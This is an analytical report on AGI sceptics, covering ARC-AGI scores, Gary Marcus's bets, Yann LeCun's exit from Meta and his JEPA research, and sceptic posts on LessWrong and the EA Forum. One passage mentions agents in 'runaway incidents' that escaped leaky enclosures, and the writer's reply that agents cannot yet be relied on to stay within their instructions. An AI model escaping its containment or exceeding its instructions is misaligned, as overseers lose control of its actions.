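| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but makes the solver combine several rules or decide from the context which one applies. At least two people in a test group had solved each task. Sceptics soon cited the first results. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and under 5% for the best model. The 3% for o3 comes from a paper Chollet and colleagues published that May. Within a year the best score had passed 80%, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%.

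ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, and is scored on how few moves it needs compared with people. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and no frontier model reached 1%. The scores in the table come from Mowshowitz's November reviews of the two leading models. Anthropic's model was ahead on the standard setup. OpenAI's perfect score, which ARC Prize verified, came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and was almost 30 points higher than its score on the standard setup. Chollet wants to know whether a system can adapt by itself to something new, and with the adapted setup, part of the adapting may have happened before the game began.

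### What a solved benchmark proves

The scores refute one version of Chollet's objection, that systems built on LLMs can only repeat patterns they have memorized. He accepted this as soon as he saw o3's results in 2024. He called them a surprising and important leap and wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not.

Chollet had also said that making LLMs larger would not solve ARC, and it didn't. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-3 to about 5% with GPT-4o, despite an enormous increase in computing power. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Whether that makes o3 a new kind of system or just a well-trained LLM is partly a matter of naming. Chollet thought o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which is close to what he had recommended, but his critics could reply that it still writes one token after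 another.

Chollet said in advance that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI, so he was not moving the goalposts when he repeated this afterwards. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He also predicted that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version scored 3%. But AI has caught up faster with each version of the test. It took five years for a system to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1, less than one year on ARC-AGI-2, and under eight months on ARC-AGI-3. If that continues, his criterion could soon be hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

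A high ARC score leaves doubt about how the model achieved it. Keeping the tasks secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. A computer can check every answer, so ARC is the kind of task that AI will master first under Karpathy's theory. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence therefore applies to his own test, since a model might be very good at unfamiliar grids and less good at an unfamiliar job.

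His claim that LLMs delayed AGI is harder to assess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if researchers had worked on other methods after 2022, and models' puzzle scores have no bearing on the part about secrecy. But the claim has become less plausible as LLM-based systems have mastered each test he devised. In 2025 he said his own estimate had fallen from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to show real adaptability. By early 2026 he expected AGI around 2030 or soon after. His own forecast was then close to that of Hassabis, although he still expected AGI to need ideas beyond scaling and had founded a company, Ndea, to look for them.

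### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus has tried to settle the argument with money. The offer he made to Musk in 2022 followed Musk's remark that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus and Ernest Davis proposed five tasks:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what they want;
- read a novel and answer questions about its plot, characters and meaning;
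- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Under the terms Marcus offered in 2022, Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks by the end of 2029. Marcus put up $100,000, and others added to the stake. In April 2024, after Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered him a second bet, for $1 million. Musk accepted neither. He would very probably have lost the second bet, but he would now have a good chance of winning the first. AI agents already write long programs and computer-checked proofs, and a model that can follow a film or a novel would complete a third task, so Musk could win without a robot that can cook. The words "bug-free"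 and "any" make the terms harder to meet, which helps Marcus.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus, which they announced at the end of 2024. Its ten tasks include four of the five from the offer to Musk, omitting the one about the cook. The additions include writing a biography without inventing facts, writing a legal brief without inventing cases and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The last three tasks are much harder: producing a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality scientific discovery, all with little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

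Brundage stands to lose ten times what he can win, so the bet makes financial sense only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. To win, he also needs AI to do at least one of the three prize-level tasks, even if it does all the other seven. The bet was still open in December 2026, with a year to run. The ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging for him on the video game task, though the benchmark's games are simpler than commercial ones. Mathematics looks like his best hope for the scientific discovery, if the judges accept a mathematical result as science. Whether the books and screenplays qualify will depend on taste.

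Bets have an advantage over essays because both sides have to say beforehand what would prove them wrong, but the results can still mislead. Marcus could win his bet with Brundage because no AI-written novel impresses the judges, even if AI does most office work and makes its own discoveries by then. That win would be weak evidence that he was right to doubt deep learning. Brundage agreed to a high bar and a short deadline, so he could lose despite being much closer to the truth about the speed of progress.

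### Who gets a long reply

These cases cannot show how often dissenters get an answer, because they mostly involve people who were willing to write long replies. Musk's silence is included only because Marcus publicized the offers. The cases do not include employees whose managers ignored their doubts or bloggers whose careful essays nobody answered.

These dissenters also had unusual advantages. Sutton and LeCun have Turing Awards, and Chollet had created software that much of the field used. Narayanan and Kapoor had already published a well-known book on AI. Dettmers and Fu work on closely related problems, so Fu could check the argument about memory without learning a new subject. Patel interviews people for a living, and a guest who disagrees with him makes for a better episode.

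Most of those who replied were not running a frontier lab either. Karpathy had his own education company at the time, Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, and Fu worked for a firm that serves other developers. Hassabis, the exception, wrote one post. The labs also responded to Chollet by letting ARC Prize test their models and then advertising the scores. This is real engagement with his test, but also good marketing when the scores are high. To find out how the industry usually treats dissent, somebody would have to list dissenting essays, including obscure ones, before looking at how people received them, and then count the replies.

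## Careers and funding: Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

Unlike Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun had a job in the AI industry to lose. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he said for years that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence, while the company spent billions of dollars on them. In the summer of 2025, Meta reorganized its AI work and put a 28-year-old newcomer above him. He left at the end of the year, and by March 2026 his new company had raised about $1 billion. Some commentators took his exit as proof that Meta had no room for doubters, but several other things had also gone wrong for him in 2025.

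### What LeCun wanted to build

In *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from his time at Meta, LeCun said that intelligent beings understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that LLMs did none of these things or did them only in a very primitive way. He proposed training AI mainly on video, which requires a different method from training on text.

An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A simple video model therefore produces a single frame, and its training penalizes differences between that frame's pixels and those of the actual frame. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun told a Paris conference in July 2026 that this gives a blurry average instead of a prediction.

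For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and one pixel will have brightness 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right. A model that predicts brightness p has an expected squared error of ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is smallest when p = ½. The best-scoring prediction is therefore two half-visible balls, one on each side, which never happens.

LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. One neural network, the encoder, summarizes the earlier and later parts of a video as two lists of numbers. Another network, the predictor, predicts the second summary from the first, and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual summary. The system never has to generate the later frames, so if somebody drops a bottle, the summary can record that the bottle falls and leave out the unpredictable path of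 each droplet.

The predictor can also take an action as input, such as a movement of a robot's arm. That makes the system a world model in LeCun's sense. To plan, an agent uses the model to predict the results of many sequences of actions, then carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

The method fails if the encoder gives every video the same summary, because the distance is then always zero and the system learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of their work on JEPA aims to prevent it, for instance by penalizing summaries that vary too little from one video to the next. *ER-JEPA* (2026) lists the main versions so far. I-JEPA (2023) predicts summaries of the hidden parts of a picture, V-JEPA (2024) does this for video, and LLM-JEPA (2026) adds the method to ordinary next-word prediction. LLM-JEPA makes it harder to present the two approaches as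 rivals, because JEPA could become part of a better LLM.

LeCun's most quoted argument for video is that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data by sight as all the text on the internet contains. He puts that text at about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. His arithmetic holds up. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through roughly 260 million bytes a year, and would need about 380,000 years. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has spent about 63 million seconds seeing by the age of four, so the eyes would have to deliver 1.6 million bytes a second, which is plausible for two optic nerves with a million fibres each.

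The implications of these calculations are less clear. LeCun grants that most of the bytes repeat earlier ones, though he thinks video is still dense with information about how the world works. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and grow up intelligent. And if Karpathy is right that evolution supplies much of what a newborn zebra can do, a child doesn't start from nothing either.

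The argument about blur has also lost some force. Current video generators produce sharp results because they draw one possible future instead of averaging all of them. In the column *Забравете ChatGPT и Claude*, Olson describes Google DeepMind's bet on world models, Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move through. LeCun can still argue that drawing unneeded details is inefficient, but a company with enough chips can tolerate some inefficiency.

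### A dissenter with a title

LeCun joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, in December 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR. He ran it for five years and was then chief AI scientist for seven. In June 2023, around the time of a Meta event in Paris, he predicted that LLMs would be a passing fad, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. Meta had released its own LLM, Llama, four months earlier. LeCun continued to make such remarks for more than two years without losing his post, so Meta evidently tolerated the opinion while its LLM work was going well.

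FAIR was already declining by the spring of 2025. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, announced on April 1 that she would leave at the end of May after eight years. Fortune (2025) quoted a description of the laboratory as "dying a slow death". Pineau's announcement came a few days before Meta released Llama 4, so that model's failure can't have caused the trouble at FAIR.

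Llama 4 disappointed people in the field, and Meta's published scores added to the disappointment because outside testers who ran the same benchmarks often got different results, as Briefly's *Yann LeCun* recounts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then looked for new people. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also gave the new organization its own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025).

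Meta also tightened its control over what researchers could publish. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cites a report by The Information, based on six sources, that FAIR's projects now needed a stricter internal review before release. In September, LeCun considered resigning, partly because of Zhao's appointment. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. The layoffs may have confirmed his decision, but he had already been considering it for at least a month.

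The Financial Times first reported on November 11 that LeCun planned to leave Meta, and he confirmed it in a memo to colleagues and a public post on November 19. He wrote that he was leaving to continue a research programme he called Advanced Machine Intelligence at a new company, and that Meta would be the company's partner and have access to its innovations. Smith (2025) reported a month later that Meta would not invest in the company.

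### Whose account to believe

LeCun gave a much blunter account to the Financial Times in early January 2026, which The Decoder summarized in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. Zuckerberg was furious, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" in research, and said that staying at Meta had become "politically difficult". He was sure that many people there, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but he said he was "not wrong".

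LeCun wasn't a neutral source on Llama 4. He was raising money at the time, and a reputation for speaking out could help him as a founder. By his own account, he had also had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLMs since the first Llama, so he was describing other people's work. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* notes that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier attributed the mismatched scores to differences between cloud services. That might explain small gaps. But LeCun is the more believable of the two on this point because he named a specific practice, even though doing so strained his relations with a future partner.

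A Meta spokesperson confirmed that LeCun was leaving, but the company did not immediately answer Benzinga's questions about the Financial Times interview. The best independent check is a Bloomberg report by Wagner and Griffin, *Meta AI pioneer LeCun announces exit, plans new startup*. People familiar with the company told Bloomberg that LeCun had struggled to get resources for his projects as Meta concentrated on competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that his open criticism had led to clashes. After Llama 4, several employees tried to keep him out of the spotlight, including at public speaking events, because they no longer thought he represented Meta's strategy and did not trust him to stay on message about LLMs.

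By July LeCun had softened his criticism, telling the Paris conference that Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his research and that the problem was the company's direction. He also said Meta was a poor fit for world models because their first uses would be in factories and engines, and Meta doesn't sell software to control them. That support is hard to reconcile with the report that he couldn't get resources, but they could both be true if Zuckerberg liked the work and still gave the computing power to teams with a deadline. LeCun also had a reason to be polite if the partnership was going ahead.

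### Why he left

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson attributed LeCun's departure to his views. In *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025), published the day after the first reports, she wrote that a scientist who thinks Big Tech is chasing the wrong breakthrough probably won't last long at a company trying to catch up with the herd. The speaking events lend her explanation some support, since people at Meta did act against LeCun over what he said about LLMs. But he was never reported to have lost his title or been ordered to stay silent, and the same views had not been an obstacle in 2023.

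LeCun's account of Llama 4 also counts against the idea that Meta was punishing dissent. If Zuckerberg sidelined the entire generative AI organization, then people who believed in LLMs lost their standing in the same months as LeCun, the best-known skeptic. Like him, they had been at Meta before the summer, and Zuckerberg had decided that outsiders would do better and paid to hire them. LeCun's opinions didn't protect him, but they don't seem to be why he lost his standing.

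Losing rank clearly hurt LeCun. He objected at length to having Wang as his boss, and Zhao's appointment reportedly made him consider resigning. But according to Benzinga's summary of the interview, he said Wang wasn't directing his work. The new reporting line was an insult and a sign of where the company was going, more than a change in his daily work.

Meta's shift from research to products explains the most about LeCun's departure. It accounts for the reported shortage of resources, the review of papers and the layoffs, and it affected researchers at FAIR whatever they thought about LLMs. It also began before Llama 4. LeCun told the Financial Times that product teams had long ignored new ideas from research and chosen what was safe and proven. Meta was also moving away from releasing its models openly, a practice he had championed for years. He had political differences with Zuckerberg,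 who was friendlier to the Trump administration.

In the memo, LeCun said he was leaving to found a company and wrote that many applications of his research lay outside Meta's business. He later made the same point in more detail when talking about factories, so it was probably more than the usual courtesy of a resignation letter. Investors were also offering enormous sums to well-known researchers, so he gave up less by leaving than he would have five years earlier. He might have left even if Meta had given him a free hand and a large share of its chips.

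### AMI Labs

LeCun named the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, and based it in Paris. He became executive chairman and left the chief executive job to Alexandre LeBrun, telling the Financial Times that he was too disorganized for it, "and also too old". In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, about twice what people had expected, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, Jeff Bezos's investment firm and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the backers. The team included Laurent Solly, a former Meta vice-president.

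The investors need not have seen the round as a bet against LLMs, as Oreskovic (2026) called it. They got about 23% of a company then worth $4.5 billion. Leaving aside the wait and later dilution, that price is fair if AMI Labs has a 5% chance of becoming worth $90 billion and otherwise becomes worthless. An investor can think that LeCun is probably wrong and still want a share in case he is right. Nvidia, one of the investors, also sells the chips that both sides use.

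Other investors were also funding world models, an idea that had supposedly been shut out. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had raised $1 billion in February, and Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent all released world models within two weeks of one another that spring. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds. LeCun complained on a podcast that the term was becoming a buzzword.

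LeBrun also warned that AMI Labs would start with fundamental research and had no quick product to sell. LeCun had said in January 2026 that early "baby" versions of its systems should be ready within a year, and full-scale ones a few years later. Fortune had reported in November 2025 that world models might need a decade to mature. In September 2026, co-founder Michael Rabbat told a conference that the company would talk about its work when it was ready, and later wrote that it planned no announcements about products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

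### Technical results since the exit

The research published so far is encouraging for JEPA but is still far from producing a machine that can plan. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun's circle released preprints in late May 2026 that supported the kind of summary JEPA tries to predict, but also showed that the current models were brittle.

On October 29, LeCun and Randall Balestriero made a bolder claim, posting a study in which a small model represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* that an AI influencer announced on X that LeCun had been right. The study is almost certainly *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which dates from the same month and includes a text model with 109 million parameters. A model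 660 times that size would have about 72 billion parameters, as does the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family, which the paper uses for comparison.

The hypothesis in the title is that models trained on different kinds of data come to organize the world in the same way. To test it, researchers take about a thousand captioned pictures and compare which pictures a vision model places close together with which captions a text model places close together. The score is roughly the share of nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. The table gives the scores of the paper's JEPA text models, averaged over four training runs.

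| Vision model used for comparison | Text JEPA | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 0.168 | about 0.16 |
| CLIP, base size | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| CLIP, large | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| CLIP, huge | 0.212 | 0.210 |

The JEPA models scored slightly higher with DINOv2 and about the same with CLIP. The model with 109 million parameters scored higher still with DINOv2, at 0.193. That is high for such a small model, but it still means that the two models share fewer than two of every ten neighbours. A controlled comparison in the same paper is better evidence for the method. When the researchers trained one model with JEPA and another by next-word prediction on identical texts, the JEPA model agreed more closely with a separately trained image model, by 0.037 (error range 0.026 to 0.048).

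The headline about "a better picture of the world" goes too far. The JEPA models were trained on texts attached to images, which are very similar to the captions the test asks about. The researchers found that removing captions that appeared in both made almost no difference, but the remaining training text was still the same kind of material. A general LLM also has to use its parameters for subjects such as tax law and Python. The score doesn't measure whether a model can plan or solve a problem, which are the abilities LeCun and the LLM companies disagree about.

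Over the same period LLMs improved faster than he had led people to expect. In 2023 he called them a "passing fad", but they now write most of the code at the leading labs. He has partly adjusted his view. In March 2026 he told WIRED that LLMs were "becoming really good at generating code" and would be useful in many areas, but would not lead to human-level intelligence at all (reprinted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). His favourite evidence is still the lack of fully self-driving cars and domestic robots. These gaps are good evidence that machines that have to move about lack something, but weaker evidence about mathematics or office work, where LLM agents have gone much further without the understanding of the physical world that he considers essential.

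### "LLM-pilled" and "deluded"

LeCun became more combative after he left. He repeated his Davos jibe about an "LLM-pilled" industry to The New York Times, in an interview quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026). He had also used the word about Meta's new recruits. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, he said that the LLM-pilled "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* also gives his reasoning, which is that the labs poach one another's engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them will risk trying anything else for fear of falling behind. This is a sensible account of how a whole industry could miss a better method, but it would apply equally well if the method they shared were the right one.

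LeCun's attacks on Dario Amodei are mostly about danger and jobs, not timelines. In April, after Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, LeCun wrote that he "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. He told people to listen to economists instead, and included himself among those to ignore, according to Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing*. That was fair advice. He also dismissed Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model over its hacking ability as "BS from self-delusion". A June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, weakens that dismissal. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

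In an interview that Forlini (2026) published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". He described effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI, as "super toxic", and said its followers in the labs suffered from paranoia. He also argued that the agents in that year's runaway incidents had done what people asked of them, that the companies had built leaky enclosures, and that better engineering would have prevented all of the incidents. One can reply that enclosures matter so much only because nobody can yet rely on the agents to stay within their instructions. But engineers can check his claim about the causes, and it did not need the remarks about people's mental health.

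The last exchange, on November 22, was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone had posted a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can monitor its use or take it back. LeCun answered that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that governments would ban open models and leave him in control. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism". His answer did not address Amodei's point, which is true of any file that people can copy. Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that Anthropic replied that it never sought a ban.

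In July LeCun proposed Tapestry, an open model that many countries would train together. Each would train a copy on its own data and send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them. He worries that people everywhere will otherwise get their information through a handful of foreign assistants. The BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years* quoted Marcus, who had long quarrelled with LeCun, as telling readers that LeCun had "systematically dismissed and ignored the work of others for years". LeCun has treated Amodei in a somewhat similar way.

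### Others who left to try something else

Two more senior researchers left frontier labs in January 2026 to work on different methods. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning, much as Sutton recommends. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there.

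Silver's and Tworek's departures fit LeCun's complaint that the big labs have narrowed what they work on, but they fit the complaint about dissent less well. Both men had helped create the methods that made their employers successful, and neither had spent years publicly saying that his company was taking the wrong approach. Wanting a different method also doesn't imply a long timeline. Silver hopes to reach superintelligence, and a person might change methods to get there sooner.

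Louis Castricato, a less senior researcher than LeCun, was in his eighth year of studying LLMs at Brown University when he concluded that the fundamental research was over and only applications remained. He quit to start a world-model company, Overworld, according to the Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). No lab had pushed him out, and he was already free to study what he liked. If people leave LLM research for world models even when nobody is pressuring them about what to say, then boredom and opportunity must explain some of the departures from the labs as well.

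### Was he marginalized?

Some Meta employees tried to keep LeCun away from speaking events because they worried he would not stay on message. That worry had nothing to do with whether LLMs can plan. In fairness, companies seldom send out speakers who say the main product is a dead end, and Meta tolerated it for longer than most would.

A company has to choose what to build, and it can deny a project resources without refuting the person who proposed it. Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals within two years, and its choice looks reasonable in hindsight. LLMs became far more capable in the following year, and AMI Labs hasn't yet announced a product. LeCun may still turn out to be right about the next twenty years.

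The word doesn't fit LeCun's position outside Meta. He had coverage in the world's leading news outlets, a billion dollars and the freedom to say what he liked, and some of the money came from companies that profit from LLMs. But he lost influence over one of the few organizations that can afford to train the largest models. His billion is about 7% of what Meta spent on its stake in Scale AI alone. If JEPA works only at the scale of today's LLMs, he will have to persuade somebody to pay for training at that scale, whereas at Meta he would at least have worked for a company that could.

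LeCun's case is also a poor guide to anyone else's. He could leave because he had a Turing Award, a professorship at New York University and recognition among investors. A young researcher at FAIR who shared his doubts faced the same publication reviews, competition for chips and round of layoffs. They could move to LLM work, look for a place at a company like LeCun's, or keep quiet, and the press would not have reported any of those choices.

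## Forum archives: sceptics on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

Most people who doubt that AGI is near are too obscure for the press to report how others respond to them. Two online forums preserve posts by some of them, along with the replies and a score for each. LessWrong started in 2009 as a group blog about reasoning, centred on the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have chosen to focus on AI safety.

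AI researchers read both sites because safety research often appears there early and its authors answer questions in the comments. Funding also depends on the discussion. One EA Forum commenter, Mjreard, estimated the movement's resources at a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. A member who argues that AGI is decades away is therefore arguing that many of these resources are going to the wrong cause.

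Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Votes from members with a lot of karma count for more, and anyone can cast a strong vote worth several ordinary ones. A score of +10 could come from two strong upvotes worth five each, or from fifteen single-point upvotes and five single-point downvotes. Karma is supposed to reward contributions worth reading, and a separate agreement vote lets readers upvote a good argument while disagreeing with its conclusion.

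### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted *The AI Timelines Scam* on LessWrong. She argued that money and social pressure push people to say AGI is near, whatever the technical evidence. Projects raise more money when they promise quick results, and her example was the Human Brain Project, which got €1.3 billion from the EU and whose founder had predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain within ten years. Fear of a rival also attracts funding. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt at machine intelligence that largely failed, alarmed the United States into spending more on computer science. Some American researchers later said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get the money.

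Taylor also objected to secrecy. She described an AI organization that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, so outsiders could not check its claims. The organization said that publishing the reasons would bring AGI sooner.

Taylor cited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as evidence that the field punishes its critics. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not produce AGI, and he recalled that AI researchers at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Taylor saw the same attitude in the replies to Marcus in 2018. She quoted LeCun, who complained that Marcus offered no solutions, and a DeepMind researcher, who advised Marcus to submit papers to a conference instead of writing for The New Yorker. Taylor reasoned that if critics must have a working alternative before they speak, the public will hear only from people with a plan for building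 AGI.

Taylor did not claim to know that AGI was more than 20 years away, and she thought most of the distortion was unconscious. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, complained in the comments that this made "scam" a strange word for it. He added that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Another commenter thought the pressure was towards long timelines, because researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding considered them the respectable view. The commenter also pointed out that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all said that AGI was far off.

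One reply pointed out that the tweet people attacked Marcus for mostly amounted to "I told you so", so it was natural for them to argue about credit. Another traced the disagreement to a draft analysis on Taylor's side, which gave a 99% probability that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. The commenter thought the probability was closer to 50%. Zachary Lipton, a professor whose tweet Taylor had quoted as an example of hostility, wrote that she had left out the context and that he was more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was. She apologized and added a note to the post.

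Someone nominated Taylor's post when LessWrong members later reviewed the best posts of 2019. One reviewer thought she had not supported her hypothesis well but found it useful to think about. Another said the post had made it easier to stop treating timelines as the central question. A third preferred the comments to the post and advised against including it among the year's best. Readers clearly engaged with Taylor's argument on its merits, though much of the discussion was about her title.

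### Yarrow Bouchard's posts

Yarrow Bouchard argued against near-term AGI on the EA Forum throughout 2025. The April post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited low scores on ARC-AGI-2 and gave a dozen other reasons, including that stock prices did not reflect the arrival of AGI, that AI could not yet replace human translators, and that some of the people making bold forecasts had made wrong ones before. Bouchard ended the post by jokingly thanking Altman, Amodei, LeCun, Musk and others for their notes on sixteen drafts.

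*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) appeared in October as a rough draft for a week in which the forum invites unpolished posts. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), posted three weeks later, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues, much as Chollet does, that general intelligence means learning quickly and efficiently, that current models acquire a large stock of skills very inefficiently, and that making them larger will not change that. In the comments, Bouchard listed other obstacles, including the difficulty of learning from video and the shortage of human examples to imitate.

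Bouchard often pointed out that most AI researchers also doubt that AGI is close, citing a survey with a median estimate more than 20 years away. But that survey doesn't support odds of 1 in 1,000. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, a median of 20 years would imply a chance of about 22% within seven years. A person can expect AGI much later than that median and still put the seven-year chance far above 0.1%.

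The last post in the series, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025), was written for people reading it after a future crash. Bouchard hoped the crash would make members re-examine their beliefs, as they had after the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's main donors. The post's best technical evidence was Toby Ord's calculation that another improvement the size of a GPT generation, through reinforcement learning alone, would take a million times as much total computing power. Bouchard expected believers to avoid admitting they were wrong, either by reinterpreting their predictions until they seemed correct, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil does, or by postponing them every year, as Musk has with self-driving Teslas.

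A crash would be weak evidence about AGI, though, because investors can overpay for a technology that keeps improving. Bouchard's earlier argument from the stock market has a similar problem. A LessWrong commenter answered another sceptic's version by pointing out that the institutions that move prices mostly aren't thinking about when AGI will arrive.

### The replies and the votes

In the top reply to the December post, Mjreard agreed that the movement overestimated how close AGI was but thought the evidence too weak for Bouchard's confidence. Bouchard had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Mjreard answered that many of those experts might still see a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify the work on safety. Arepo objected that money spent on AI might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament,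 and that some AI safety proposals could themselves start a war. David Mathers added that the survey did not establish the 10% figure either. The participants argued seriously about what to do under uncertainty and did not divide simply into supporters and opponents of Bouchard.

Votes changed over time, so the table gives the date of each score. For comparison, it also includes *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), which was posted in the same week as Bouchard's first post, and a list of tips on clear communication that Bouchard added to *Yarrow's Quick takes*.

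| Post | Published | Karma | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* | April 6, 2025 | +41 | November 7, 2025 |
| the same post | | +35 | February 12, 2026 |
| Elmore, on timelines | April 9, 2025 | +141 | July 11, 2026 |
| Bouchard, communication tips | May 4, 2025 | +49 | May 22, 2026 |
| Bouchard, on AGI by 2032 | October 16, 2025 | +24 | March 21, 2026 |
| Bouchard, on scaling | November 8, 2025 | +8 | August 1, 2026 |
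| Bouchard, on the bubble | December 5, 2025 | +39 | June 14, 2026 |

All of these posts have positive scores, and the December post scored nearly as high as the first. Holly Elmore, who wrote that members already knew the danger was too close and should get on with stopping it, scored more than three times as high, but her name may have attracted votes because she leads the campaign group PauseAI US. Bouchard's communication tips scored higher than everything Bouchard wrote about AGI, though that may only be because few people object to advice on using plain English.

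Readers can also approve of a post without agreeing with it, as the April post shows. When its karma was +41, it had 9 reactions of one kind and 12 of another, apparently "agree" and "disagree". If so, the post had positive karma even though slightly more readers disagreed with it than agreed. Its 54 comments are a better sign of engagement than its karma, though some are part of an argument about manners.

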